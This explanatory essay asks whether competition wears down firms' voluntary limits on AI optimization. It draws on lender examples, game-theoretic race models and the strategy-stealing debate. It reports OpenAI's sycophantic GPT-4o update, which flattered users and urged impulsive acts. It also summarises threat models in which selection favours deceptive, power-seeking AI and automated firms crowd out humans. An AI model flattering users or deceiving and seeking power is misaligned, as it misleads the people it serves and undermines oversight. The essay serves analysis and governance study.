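# Whether competition erodes self-imposed limits on AI optimization

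## What are self-imposed limits on AI optimization, and how can competition erode them?

A self-imposed limit on AI optimization is a restriction that a firm or state adopts without an outside authority requiring it. For example, a bank may let software approve loans but leave refusals to its staff, or a company may decline to train its chatbot to keep people talking. The party that keeps the limit is its holder, and a competitor that does without it is a rival.

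People usually impose limits on AI optimization because something important in a decision can't be captured in a number for a machine to maximize. The usual worry is that rivals will be cheaper or faster, so the limit will be abandoned whatever its merits. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe argued more generally that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners on safety, and can also push them to sacrifice any other human value that trades off against competitive performance. Dafoe, a political scientist who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, called this value erosion.

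### Objectives, proxies and goods that resist measurement

To optimize is to search among possible actions for the one that scores highest on some measure, called the objective. People often can't measure what they want, so they substitute something they can measure, called a proxy. For example, schools use test scores as a proxy for education.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a proxy went wrong in the company's own training. To train a chatbot by reinforcement learning, OpenAI has the model write several responses to a prompt, rates them with a set of reward signals, and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals measure qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. In an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The updated model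 flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and some other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said before launch that the model "felt" slightly off. But automated evaluations and a trial with a small number of users had good results, and OpenAI relied on those results and launched the update. It began to withdraw the update within days and later called the launch the wrong decision.

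One response is to look for a better measure, and OpenAI promised better evaluations, along with more weight for testers' judgement. Economists have a reason to be wary of relying on better measures. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs with several tasks, or with one task that has several dimensions, and used the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores as an illustration. In a later lecture, summarised by MIT Sloan, Holmström explained that teachers whose pay depends on scores may neglect creativity, which is hard to measure, while a fixed salary leads to more balanced effort. His remedy was to weaken the incentive on what is easy to measure, rather than to add a score for creativity.

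In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modelled the same problem mathematically for an AI agent whose reward depends on only some of the world's attributes. They identified conditions under which optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy, from any starting state, eventually leaves the person the agent serves arbitrarily worse off. Roughly, the agent sacrifices attributes its reward omits to increase those it includes.

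In the model, leaving a good out of the formula damages it, so omission alone cannot protect it. Protecting it requires a limit on the optimization itself, such as keeping the optimizer away from the decision where the good is at stake, or refusing to optimize the particular number whose optimization would deplete it.

Adding the missing good to the formula does not rule out catastrophe either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about every attribute humans care about, and still finds conditions under which partly or fully catastrophic proxies exist. In a simpler example from the paper, the world consists of the points between 0 and 1, and the proxy ranks highest the point that humans rank lowest. The optimizer is more likely to pick points with higher proxy values, and a parameter k sets how strongly it favors them. The probabilities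 fluctuate at small k, but as k rises, they concentrate entirely on the point humans rank lowest.

These results show what can happen under stated conditions. They support the claim that a rough approximation of something valuable is not automatically safer than no approximation, and that a stronger optimizer can make the outcome of using a bad one worse. That is enough to make a self-imposed limit reasonable. The results do not establish that an ordinary proxy ends in catastrophe, and human judges use bad proxies too. A loan officer, for example, may be swayed by a good suit.

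### Two kinds of limit

A reserved decision is one that the holder keeps for humans even where an AI system could make it. Dafoe listed loans, employment and criminal sentencing among the consequential decisions that AI already helps to make. A mid-sized lender, for example, might let software read every application and approve loans, but allow only a loan officer to refuse one, and only after talking to the applicant. The software could also issue the refusals, more cheaply and perhaps with fewer bad loans. The lender holds back because it believes that a person it turns away deserves a hearing from somebody who might change their mind, but its loan records don't show whether the applicant got one.

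An excluded target is a good or behaviour that the holder refuses to optimize for. The standard example is a chat service that will not train for time spent. Time is a tempting target because it is easy to measure, but optimizing for it could displace the benefit to the user, which is hard to measure. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, the post in which the company promised to keep its chatbot free of advertising, notes that the most useful exchange might be a short one.

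OpenAI has adopted a limit of this kind. In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company said it cared more about whether users had done what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It was more direct in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), which states, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT."

How much such a sentence excludes depends on its wording. In the 2025 post, OpenAI added that it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign of usefulness. Anthropic groups return visits with time spent, as engagement metrics that do not necessarily reflect helpfulness. The limit also concerns what a company does with a measurement, so a company can record time spent without optimizing for it. In October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes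 a day*, OpenAI published figures on how long teenagers use its chatbot. It also reported that in nearly half of the teen conversations where a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. OpenAI has to record usage time to produce these figures.

A restriction that a company is compelled to adopt is not self-imposed in the sense used here. For example, the same article mentions that, to settle claims that it designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children, Meta agreed in August to pay up to $18 billion and to limit teenagers' use of the platforms.

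A limit on the speed of development is another kind of limit. A developer that pledges to pause training until its safeguards are ready restricts when a more capable system will exist, but not which decisions that system may make or what it may optimize. Because pause pledges are voluntary and put a developer at a disadvantage to its rivals, they can still show how well promises of that sort hold up. But breaking a pause pledge is different from removing a limit on what a system may decide, as a lender does when it automates its refusals, and the two should not be counted together.

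### Competitive pressure

The lender faces competitive pressure, a more precise term than "competition". Dafoe defines it as how much a party's chance of winning rises when it puts a little more into winning and the other side's effort stays fixed. Because putting more into winning means giving up some of something else the party values, competitive pressure also measures how much the party's chance of winning rises when it sacrifices a little more of that other thing.

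He says the slope is flat if the contest is a lottery, or if one side is so far ahead or behind that effort makes no difference. It can be steep if the sides are closely matched and effort reliably improves performance.

An S-shaped curve reproduces all three. Let d be the holder's lead in points of performance, negative if it trails, and let s stand for the part luck plays. Suppose the chance of winning is

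p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/s))

The slope is then p(1 − p)/s. With s at 10 and the sides level, one more point of performance adds about 2.5 percentage points to the chance of winning. For a holder 30 points ahead or behind, it adds less than half a percentage point. With s at 100, where the outcome is nearly random, it adds only a quarter of a percentage point even when the sides are level. These numbers are invented to illustrate only the shape of the relationship.

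The same limit can cost the lender almost nothing in one market and ruin it in another. If it is the only lender in a remote district, automating refusals would win it almost no business. If it competes on a comparison site where borrowers click on the lowest rate, paying a few loan officers may raise its rate enough to move it from first place to fourth.

A holder has a competitive reason to yield when the slope multiplied by the value of winning exceeds the value it places on the sacrificed good. A steep slope is therefore not enough by itself, since two lenders under the same pressure may value a fair hearing very differently. Dafoe expects that as pressure rises, some parties will drop out because they cannot keep up, and those that remain will put more into winning and less into other goods.

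This argument assumes that keeping a limit puts a firm at a competitive disadvantage. Buyers sometimes pay extra for safety, as with baby products, and in those markets competition strengthens the standard. Dafoe accepts this and suggests that the safety at risk is the part that does not help anyone win. Similarly, if borrowers choose the lender because a person will hear them out, competition supports that part of the limit and threatens only the rest.

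The hostility between competitors and the technology itself also matter, along with how close the competitors are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, modelled states that can deploy a technology before they have learned to minimize its risks. If the competitors are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state is not very capable, the trailing state does not use the risky technology unless it catches up, though high hostility can change this. Dafoe (2022), in the handbook chapter *AI Governance*, pointed out that the strategic value of more nuclear weapons levelled off once a state could reliably strike back, so a 300th warhead added little. He offered the conjecture that AI may have a persistently steep "strategic gradient", meaning that further advances would keep adding substantial strategic value, which would leave no comfortable point at which to stop.

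Competitive pressure on one party to loosen its own limit differs from a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers a standard because others may, and all end up worse off by their own judgment. A lender can face strong pressure from one cheaper rival even when no race is under way.

### Four ways a limit can end

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Dafoe described two things that can happen when one group adopts something advantageous. Competitive pressure may force the other groups to adopt it too, or they may lose their resources to the fitter group. Either could happen to the lender, and there are at least two other possible outcomes.

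Suppose first that the lender never gives in. Its officers keep hearing applicants, and its costs stay higher. Borrowers drift to a rival with better rates, and after some years the lender closes or shrinks to a few branches, with its principle still intact. This is selection, in which firms that keep their limits shrink or fail while rivals grow.

The board might instead see the same figures early and announce that software will handle refusals from January, because every other lender's does. This is abandonment, in which a holder openly drops its limit to keep up with competitors. The business survives and may thrive. The classification depends on motive, since a lender might also automate refusals because it has come to believe that its officers were prejudiced, which would have little to do with competition.

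Dilution is harder to spot, because the lender keeps the limit in name while weakening it. The lender still promises on its website that a person reviews every refusal, but each officer now has two hundred cases a day and sees the software's recommendation first, and a manager questions officers who disagree with it. Alternatively, the lender redefines "refusal" so that an application the software marks as incomplete lapses without reaching an officer.

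A company can also end up optimizing for a target it has excluded without changing the training objective. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, an online essay, argues that companies compare versions of a chatbot on live users to decide which updates to release, and that this implicitly optimizes for keeping users. OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things it looks at in such tests. The essay proposes a mechanism and a way to measure it, but doesn't show that any company's model has drifted in this way.

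Advertising can also erode self-imposed limits. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, advertisers can pay by the view or by the click. A company that sells views has some reason to want people to use its service more, even if no one trains the model to increase the time they spend on it. Anthropic has argued that advertising incentives, once a product has them, tend to expand and blur boundaries that used to be clear. Anthropic is a competitor with a business model to defend, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. None of this is evidence that OpenAI diluted its limit. Showing that would require comparing the content of its promise at two dates, because a narrow promise may have been narrow from the start.

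The fourth ending is override, in which a customer, owner or government forces or punishes the holder. The lender's officers, managers and board may all want to keep human refusals, but an investment fund that buys most of its loans could make automated scoring of every application a condition of the next contract, or a new parent company could move all lending onto its own system. In either case, the limit ends because a more powerful party decided the matter, not because the lender lost a contest for borrowers or changed its mind.

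Counting bankruptcies among those who adopt a limit would miss most of this erosion. Suppose twenty lenders adopt the limit. Ten years later, one has failed, six have openly automated refusals, seven still require an officer's signature but leave officers no time to withhold it, two have dropped the limit at the request of an owner or funder, and four still do what they promised. Sixteen of the limits have ended, but only one lender has gone bankrupt. A survey of published policies would also undercount the erosion, because it would find eleven limits in place, including the seven that no longer have any effect. Even the one bankruptcy may have been caused by bad property loans rather than the limit.

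### Outcompeted in what, by whom, and over what period

A claim that a company or state was "outcompeted" needs to specify what it lost ground in, which might be customers, revenue, technical capability or, for a state, military power. These measures can diverge. For example, a lender can lose market share and stay profitable for decades, and a chat service can earn less per user than its rivals and still have the better model. The claim also needs to specify the comparison, because falling behind otherwise similar firms that lack the limit is much stronger evidence of the limit's effect than falling behind one unusually well-funded rival.

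The period matters because of first-mover advantage, the lasting gain from deploying before rivals. The holder may lose a generation of customers over two years of higher rates if borrowers rarely switch lenders. But if borrowers switch easily, it can keep its officers, watch how automated refusals work out at other lenders, and adopt them later if it must.

A limit can also end up protecting fewer people even if its holder survives and keeps it. If the lender never fails or compromises, but its share of a stable market falls from a tenth to a fiftieth, it will hold four fifths fewer hearings, assuming it refuses the same proportion of applicants as before. The applicants who would have had those hearings now go to lenders whose software turns them down. This is leakage, the movement of a restricted activity to parties or places that a rule does not reach. Assessing the effect of competition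 therefore means finding out whether keeping the limit causes a holder to lose customers, revenue or power to comparable rivals too quickly to recover, and how much of the protected activity remains under the limit when it does.

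## Why would an organisation that keeps such limits lose ground?

People usually make the case in one sentence: whoever lets the machines decide will beat whoever doesn't. That sentence rests on five premises.

1. AI comes to make the decisions in question better, faster or more cheaply than people do.
2. A party that keeps those decisions human therefore performs worse than it otherwise could.
3. Performance determines who grows, or who gains power.
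4. Nothing offsets the cost of the limit.
5. The holder cannot make up the lost ground later.

This wording suits a reserved decision, such as the lender's rule that only a loan officer may refuse an applicant, but it needs a small change for an excluded target. A rival that trains its chatbot to increase the time users spend on it gains an advantage if the chatbot gets more of something the rival can sell, even if it doesn't make better decisions.

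Under the last premise, an organisation cannot wait to see how rivals fare and copy them later. The argument also concerns organisations that keep their limit, but a board persuaded by the argument might drop its limit before losing any customers, even if the premises are false.

### Four versions of the argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom published an early version of this argument in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004). He imagined digital minds that can copy and alter themselves, and asked which kinds would multiply. In one of his scenarios, minds find it efficient to replace their own faculties with standard modules from specialist suppliers, until the economy is busy but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds stay conscious, but those that only work multiply faster and eventually crowd out those that spend time on play or conversation. Bostrom concluded that under certain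 conditions only a globally coordinated policy could prevent such outcomes. He was writing about the very long run, not about how fast a present-day company would lose business.

Andrew Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021) applies the argument to ordinary firms through the story of a "Production Web". In the story, companies adopt software that recommends more profitable decisions and then starts to manage their staff directly. Companies that don't heavily automate their decisions begin to fall behind, which pushes the others to automate further. The most automated companies trade more and more with one another until they need nothing from anyone else, and they eventually use up resources that humans need to survive.

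Critch then changed the details but kept the same ending. In some versions, engineers lose their jobs before managers do, or banks automate to keep up with the flow of transactions. In another, regulators demand more reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the automated companies, and stricter countries either follow or decline in importance. Critch calls the pattern a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends to continue whichever party carries out each step. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and that person hurries to rejoin them. A single firm that keeps a limit is in much the same position. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to go elsewhere is sometimes easier than persuading one member.

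Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, applied evolutionary theory more literally in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection requires variation, a way for traits to carry over, and differences in how well variants spread. He argued that AI systems meet these conditions, and that competition among companies and militaries will favour systems that automate human roles, deceive others and gain power. In his version, selection acts on the AI systems themselves. If a company refuses to deploy a deceptive system, the system has one less place to spread but can still spread elsewhere.

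Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make the broadest version of this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they need humans to work, buy things, pay taxes and fight. If AI can do the work, that need weakens, and so do voting and consumer choice. They expect companies that keep strict human oversight to face a significant competitive disadvantage, "potentially to the point of becoming uncompetitive". Their summary leaves out the "potentially": "Those who resist these pressures will eventually be displaced by those who do not."

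Only Critch and Kulveit et al. make a direct claim about a company like the lender, and neither measures how much such a company loses. Critch offers stories in which market forces he finds realistic lead to the same outcome in several ways. Kulveit et al. reason from incentives they expect to strengthen as AI improves. Critch also mentions research showing that industries have sometimes raced to the top or the middle on safety, and that competition is likely to work differently in different industries. Some organisations that keep such limits may therefore not fall behind at all.

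### How a gap in growth becomes a gap in share

"Falling behind" and "displaced" are different outcomes, and a little arithmetic shows how far apart they can be. Let the holder have size H and its rivals together have size R, measured in revenue or whatever else is at stake. The holder's odds are H/R, its share divided by the rivals' share. If the holder grows at a yearly rate g_holder and the rivals at g_rival, then each year

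new odds = old odds × (1 + g_holder) / (1 + g_rival)

To turn odds back into a share, divide them by one plus the odds. The table starts both sides at half the market.

| Holder's growth | Rivals' growth | Holder's share after 5 years | After 10 years | Years until its share is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5% | 25% | 49.5% | 49% | about 550 |
| 20% | 25% | 45% | 40% | about 54 |
| 20% | 100% | 7% | 0.6% | about 4 |

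The holder grows in every row. At 20% a year, it reaches six times its original size after ten years, though its share falls to 40% against rivals that grow at 25%. Against rivals that double every year, its share falls to 7% after five years, though it has grown to two and a half times its original size.

A limit can also make an organisation smaller without slowing its growth. If the lender's rule makes the lender 5% smaller than it would otherwise be, and it then grows as fast as everyone else, its share falls from 50% to just under 49% and stays there. Its share keeps falling only if, each year, it gives up something that its rivals reinvest.

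The formula never takes the holder's share to zero. Elimination requires some further mechanism, and most candidates depend on relative size.

Scarcity is one such mechanism. Suppose both sides spend a fixed fraction of their income on land, which is in fixed supply. If the holder's income grows 20% a year and its rival's grows 25%, then after ten years the holder's income has grown 6.2-fold, but total income and the price of land have grown almost 7.8-fold. The holder can afford only four fifths of the land it used to. A party's share of total income determines how much it can buy of anything in fixed supply.

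Kulveit and colleagues use the same mechanism to distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people stay rich or become richer while they direct a shrinking part of the economy. In the absolute case, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some struggle to afford necessities, even though total output keeps growing.

Share also matters when the price of staying in business depends on the largest competitor. For example, keeping up in some technology might cost a tenth of the leader's revenue. If two organisations start with equal revenue and the leader's doubles every year for five years, it reaches 32 times its original level, and keeping up then costs 3.2 times what either earned at the start. The organisation that kept its limits, with 2.5 times its original revenue, couldn't pay that even if it spent everything. Share matters between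 armies too, because a state that has doubled its forces is not safer if its enemy's have grown tenfold.

A lender with stable funding and loyal local customers doesn't need to worry about any of this. But if it hopes to change how lending works across the country, a falling share of national lending means it is failing.

### Where the premises can fail

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. "Better" here has to mean better by the measures that competition rewards, which may not include the hearing that the lender's officers give. AI's decisions can therefore be better in the sense the argument needs even where the limit is justified.

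The limit may not cost much, because an organisation that keeps it can still use AI for everything else. The relevant comparison is therefore between two highly automated firms, one of which keeps a single human step. If that step accounts for 2% of total costs, removing it can directly save no more than 2%.

Delay is harder to contain. Suppose a loan application takes ten hours to process, and the lender adds a one-hour hearing. A rival without hearings finishes in ten hours against the lender's eleven, and few borrowers would notice. If AI cuts the processing to six minutes, the lender takes an hour and six minutes, eleven times as long as the rival. The hearing still takes an hour, but it is now almost the whole wait. This is a reason to expect some limits to become a greater competitive disadvantage as AI improves, and it is why Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could closely oversee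 AI labour that is much faster and more complex than their own.

How far the problem spreads depends on which decisions the organisation reserves for a human. The lender requires an officer only for refusals, so its approvals go out at full speed, and the applicants who wait for an officer are people its rivals have turned down. If an officer had to confirm every approval, service would be slower for the customers the lender most wants to keep.

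An organisation can also avoid losing ground by keeping a limit in name only. Critch describes two countries that monitor each other's weapons with AI. In one version, each country's system retaliates automatically when it detects an attack. In the other, people watch the system's output but are under public orders to retaliate if it reports an attack. The human step slows the countries very little, but it doesn't protect them, because a malfunction kills everyone in both versions.

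Performance produces growth only through some channel, such as customers switching, a firm reinvesting its profits, or investors moving their money. An efficient family firm may hardly grow if it pays out most of its profit. But investors could widen the gap between companies. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power, whereas a human expert takes years to train, so capital should flow towards companies that can expand without hiring. That could turn a modest difference in costs into something like the last row of the table. How often higher costs set companies back this severely in real markets is an empirical question.

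Some borrowers may pay for a hearing, and officers may work for less at a lender they respect, which could offset the cost. This support depends on people having money and a choice of jobs. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of American output, and that for more than a century around 60% of output has gone to pay for labour. If AI replaced most of that labour without large-scale redistribution, customers who value human decisions would have less to spend. In Critch's story, the most automated companies mainly sell to each other, and they have no obvious reason to pay extra for a human decision.

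Current law can make the disadvantage worse. Kulveit and colleagues observe that employing people involves minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income taxation, while using AI brings few equivalent costs. Part of the cost of keeping a decision for people therefore comes from the tax code, which a legislature could change.

Whether an organisation that has kept such a limit can catch up depends largely on what it lacks. If it needs only software that anyone can buy, it can stop losing market share on the day it adopts the software. It won't automatically regain the share it lost, because growing at the same rate as its rivals only keeps its share constant. If it started with half the market, three years of 20% growth against rivals' 25% would leave it with 47%, a small loss. Two years of 20% growth against rivals that double annually would leave it with 26%. If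 the rivals have also used that time to collect data or sign up customers who rarely switch, the organisation may keep growing more slowly than they do even after it gives up its limit.

### Copying the winner

Much of the argument so far assumes that a party which cares about something other than winning will do less of what it takes to win. In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a reason to doubt this. He was concerned with whether humans could keep their influence in a world that also contained AI systems with their own goals.

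The name comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses and some other symmetrical games, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who owns it. If the second player had a method that always won, the first player could "steal" it by making any opening move and then playing as if they were second. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so no such method exists.

Christiano assumes that for any strategy an AI with alien goals could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence". Influence is flexible if its owner can later use it for many purposes, as with money or computing power. Suppose a hundred groups start with equal resources, and all but one have humane aims. If they all gather resources equally well, the humane groups should end up with about 99% of the total, and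 the other group's aims give it no advantage.

The same reasoning applies to firms. A charity that wants to restore wetlands might own a warehouse company. It can automate whatever its rivals automate, reinvest all its profits, and start buying wetlands in thirty years. Until then, its unusual purpose does not slow the company's growth. If the charity would rather not wait, it can spend 2% of the profits on wetlands each year. A company that would grow 25% a year by reinvesting all its profits would then grow 24.5%. This is the case in the first row of the table, where the holder still has 49% of the market after ten years.

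This weakens Bostrom's second scenario considerably. Minds that enjoy conversation could work first and talk later, as long as they still want to talk by then. It also raises a problem for Critch's story. A company run by AI that faithfully serves its shareholders would automate and trade as efficiently as any other, so it isn't clear why it would stop passing the proceeds to them. Competition may determine how a company gathers resources but still leave its owners free to decide how to use them.

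One reason is that checking what people want takes time. Suppose an automated chief executive reports to a human board every week and adjusts its plans to what the board wants. Rivals whose boards meet twice a year move faster, so the board tells its system to act without asking. Every board might prefer that all companies slow down, but each cuts its own meetings to keep up. The system still follows the board's instructions, but it makes more and more choices that the board would have made differently.

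The lender's board has kept its goals but given up one way of making decisions, so the strategy-stealing argument no longer helps. If the winning strategy is to let software refuse applicants, a lender that forbids this can't copy it. Postponing the limit until the lender is richer doesn't help either, because an applicant whom the software turns away in 2027 gains nothing from a hearing given to somebody else in 2040. Similarly, a chat service that trains its software to increase the time users spend on it can't give them those hours back once it is rich.

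Some limits that look like restrictions on means serve an end that the organisation could pursue another way. If the lender keeps its officers only because the software makes too many mistakes, it can delegate as soon as the software improves without losing anything it cared about. If it wants as many people as possible to get a hearing, it might do better to automate its refusals and spend the savings on an independent appeals office open to applicants from every lender. But if it believes that it must not itself turn anyone away unheard, it can't accept automated refusals in exchange for more hearings elsewhere. The argument that the lender will be outcompeted applies fully only in this last case, and the lender could publish the same policy for any of these reasons.

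### Does copying require understanding?

Even a party that objects to no particular method may be unable to copy a winner's strategy because it can't understand it. In the discussion beneath Christiano's essay, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, argued that there is a fundamental tension between wanting AI to be corrigible and wanting it to compete with systems that don't have to be. A corrigible AI, in this sense, respects what its users want now, including their wish to stay in control. But users make mistakes, and an AI that respects those mistakes will do worse than one that works out what its users would ultimately want and pursues it. Hostile systems may also exploit the mistakes. One mistake Dai had in mind is failing to understand a complicated strategy, which leaves people unable to copy it.

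Christiano replied that the wishes he had in mind are broad. The user tells the AI to make money and to keep the user in control of the company and its profits, rather than telling it to start a car company. The AI can then adopt methods its user would never have thought of.

Dai objected that Christiano's earlier examples were much narrower, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. He suspected Christiano was relying on narrow wishes to make the AI sound safe and on broad ones to make it sound competitive. Christiano answered that the narrow examples described components used in training, which were never meant to exceed the abilities of the people overseeing them. He said the deployed system would learn from an even smarter AI, whose judgment of which resources are useful would reflect all the knowledge available to hostile systems.

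If this works, people can keep ultimate control without having to approve each step. Reserving decisions for people is usually meant to give them much more control than that. In one of Christiano's examples, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with a physics argument that nobody can follow. The humans can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse it because they don't understand it and give up every design of that sort. A laboratory that always refuses is following a rule against acting on reasons no person can check. The rule may be wise, but a rival without it has more designs to choose from.

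Christiano and Dai also disagreed about timing. Christiano accepted that people who care less about the distant future will end up with less influence over it, but he thought this would give AI systems that care about it more a one-time advantage, rather than one that recurs every year. Dai replied that even a one-time loss might forfeit much of what people could have had. Christiano also worried that people would hand resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, a mistake they could make even if they were able to copy a winning strategy.

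### Delegation that the holder can take back

An organisation that would lose too much ground by keeping every decision human might still avoid permanent human disempowerment by making sure it can reverse course. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not permanently disempower people, who may still have effective decision rights, other ways of getting the work done, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. On their account, the loss becomes permanent only when these no longer offer a realistic way back.

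The lender could adopt a cheaper limit by letting software issue the refusals and keeping six officers, instead of employing forty to hear every applicant it means to refuse. The six would rehear a sample of cases, overturn the software where they disagreed, and know the work well enough to train others if the board changed its mind. The lender would still pay more than a rival with no officers, but the gap might be small enough to put it near the top of the table.

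However, staying able to reverse a decision takes upkeep, which is easy to neglect because it produces nothing in an ordinary year. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which firms and workers who expect software to take over a task have less reason to build the human skills it requires. Young people stop training as loan officers, experienced ones retire, and a board that could have reversed its decision in 2027 has nobody to hire in 2035. The lender's new limit is cheaper than the old one, but competition still puts pressure on it, because the six officers are an obvious saving the next time margins are tight.

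Dependence on automation can make it impossible to restore a limit, even when everyone can see the problem. In one version of Critch's story, citizens ask their governments to shut down the automated companies, but the governments find they could do so only by fighting a civil war against the companies and the people who rely on them to survive. For a single lender, the obstacle might be more ordinary, such as a funding contract that assumes instant decisions or a computer system that gives officers no way to enter a different answer.

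Reversibility also addresses only some of the reasons people adopt limits. It suits an organisation that mainly fears losing control, because the organisation can take back the power to decide. It does not help an applicant whom the software has refused without a person hearing their case. A lender that is content with reversible delegation could at least test whether it is reversible, by switching the software off for one week a year and having its officers handle every refusal.

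## When does rivalry turn into a race to the bottom?

A lender's board can give up its human hearings before it has lost a single borrower, because it expects another lender to automate refusals first. If the other board expects the same of it, both can drop their hearings in the same year, although both would rather have kept them. Lenders can therefore abandon a limit before competition has driven out any lender for keeping it.

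### Two lenders, one promise

Suppose two lenders both promise that only a loan officer may refuse an applicant. Each must decide whether to keep that promise next year without knowing what the other will do. The illustrative payoffs below combine everything a board cares about, including profit and fair hearings.

| | Other lender keeps its limit | Other lender drops its limit |
|---|---|---|
| This lender keeps its limit | 3 each | 0 for this lender, 5 for the other |
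| This lender drops its limit | 5 for this lender, 0 for the other | 1 each |

If the other lender keeps its limit, this lender gets 5 by dropping its own and 3 by keeping it. If the other lender drops its limit, this lender gets 1 by dropping its own and nothing by keeping it. Dropping is better whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Trust doesn't solve it, because a board that is sure the other lender will keep its promise gains even more by breaking its own.

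Now lower the payoff for dropping alone from 5 to 2. Perhaps few borrowers would switch for a slightly better rate, or the board would be ashamed to run the only lender in town that turns people away unheard. If p is the probability that the other lender keeps its limit, then

value of keeping = 3p

value of dropping = 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p

Keeping the promise is at least as good as dropping it once p reaches 50%. This is a trust game in which each board will do what it expects the other to do, so the promise can last, but so can a situation where both boards drop it. Lenders with the same values could therefore end up with 3 each in one city and 1 each in another.

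A limit can become fragile well before dropping it is the better choice in every case, because the more there is to gain from dropping it alone, the more a board must trust its rival to keep its own. If dropping alone yields t, and t is below 3, keeping the limit is better only when p, the probability that the rival keeps its limit, exceeds 1/(4 − t). That threshold is 67% when t is 2.5 and 91% when t is 2.9.

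More competitors also make trust harder, if one lender that drops its limit is enough to harm those that keep theirs. Suppose a board needs to be 50% confident that every competitor will keep its limit, and thinks each is 90% likely to do so. With one competitor, the board should keep its own limit. With seven that decide independently, the chance that all of them keep their limits is 48%, just below what the board needs.

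Public arguments about AI often assume a prisoner's dilemma. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, sums up the usual case for building dangerous AI as "if we don't build it, then they will". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) presents a payoff table in which racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, but rejects it, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race. This objection is serious in the trust game, because a lender that prepares to automate "just in case" lowers the other board's estimate of p and can bring about the outcome it feared.

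### How rivalry wears down precautions

The payoffs in these games aren't based on any particular situation. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) instead derived payoffs from a description of a race to build the first powerful AI. Their report became a journal article in 2016, and later papers that model AI races still cite it.

In the model, n teams compete. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 (none) and 1 (complete). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of "enmity" between teams. When e is 1, a team regards a competitor's success as no better than a disaster.

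Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both take full precautions, each has an even chance of winning. If one team cuts its precautions by a hundredth, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point, and winning is worth 1 more to it than losing. The cut also adds a 1% chance of disaster, but only in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The team gains 0.01 and loses 0.005, so it reduces its precautions, and the other team does the same. As precautions fall, winning becomes less valuable because the winner is more likely to cause a disaster. The teams stop cutting when their precaution level, s, reaches one half, which leaves a 50% chance of disaster.

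In general, teams that know nobody's capability settle at

s = µ / (en)

or at full precautions if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams instead of two would raise the chance of disaster to 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, it would fall to zero. It would also fall to zero if µ doubled, because skill would then decide most races and a cut in precautions would rarely change the winner. The quantity 1/µ is competitive pressure in Dafoe's sense.

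Knowing more can make the teams less careful. If the two teams in the first example know both capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from a half to two thirds. The stronger team always wins, but it limits its precautions to its lead divided by e. If it took more, the weaker team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking it.

Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger either. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones take the risks, and a weak team seldom has the highest score among many competitors. With e at 0.5 and µ at 5, the chance of disaster is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

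### When it pays to let a competitor go first

Teams in this model can't hold off until they see what happens to another team, but the two firms in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) can. Each firm can launch a new AI product in the first of two periods, or test it in the first and launch it in the second. An unsafe product causes a catastrophe, after which the firm withdraws it and pays for only part of the harm.

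Launching a product reveals for certain whether it is safe, while testing it may miss a problem. The two firms' products tend to be both safe or both unsafe, since many AI products derive from a few similar models. A firm that launches first with a safe product keeps more than half the market when its rival enters.

An example with invented numbers illustrates their formulas. Suppose a safe product earns 100 a period for a firm that has the whole market, and an unsafe one costs that firm 100 in liability. If both firms launch at once, they split the profit or the liability. The products are either both safe or both unsafe, with a 55% chance that they are unsafe. A firm that launches alone in the first period therefore loses 10 on average in that period, but gets a larger share of later profits if the product turns out to be safe.

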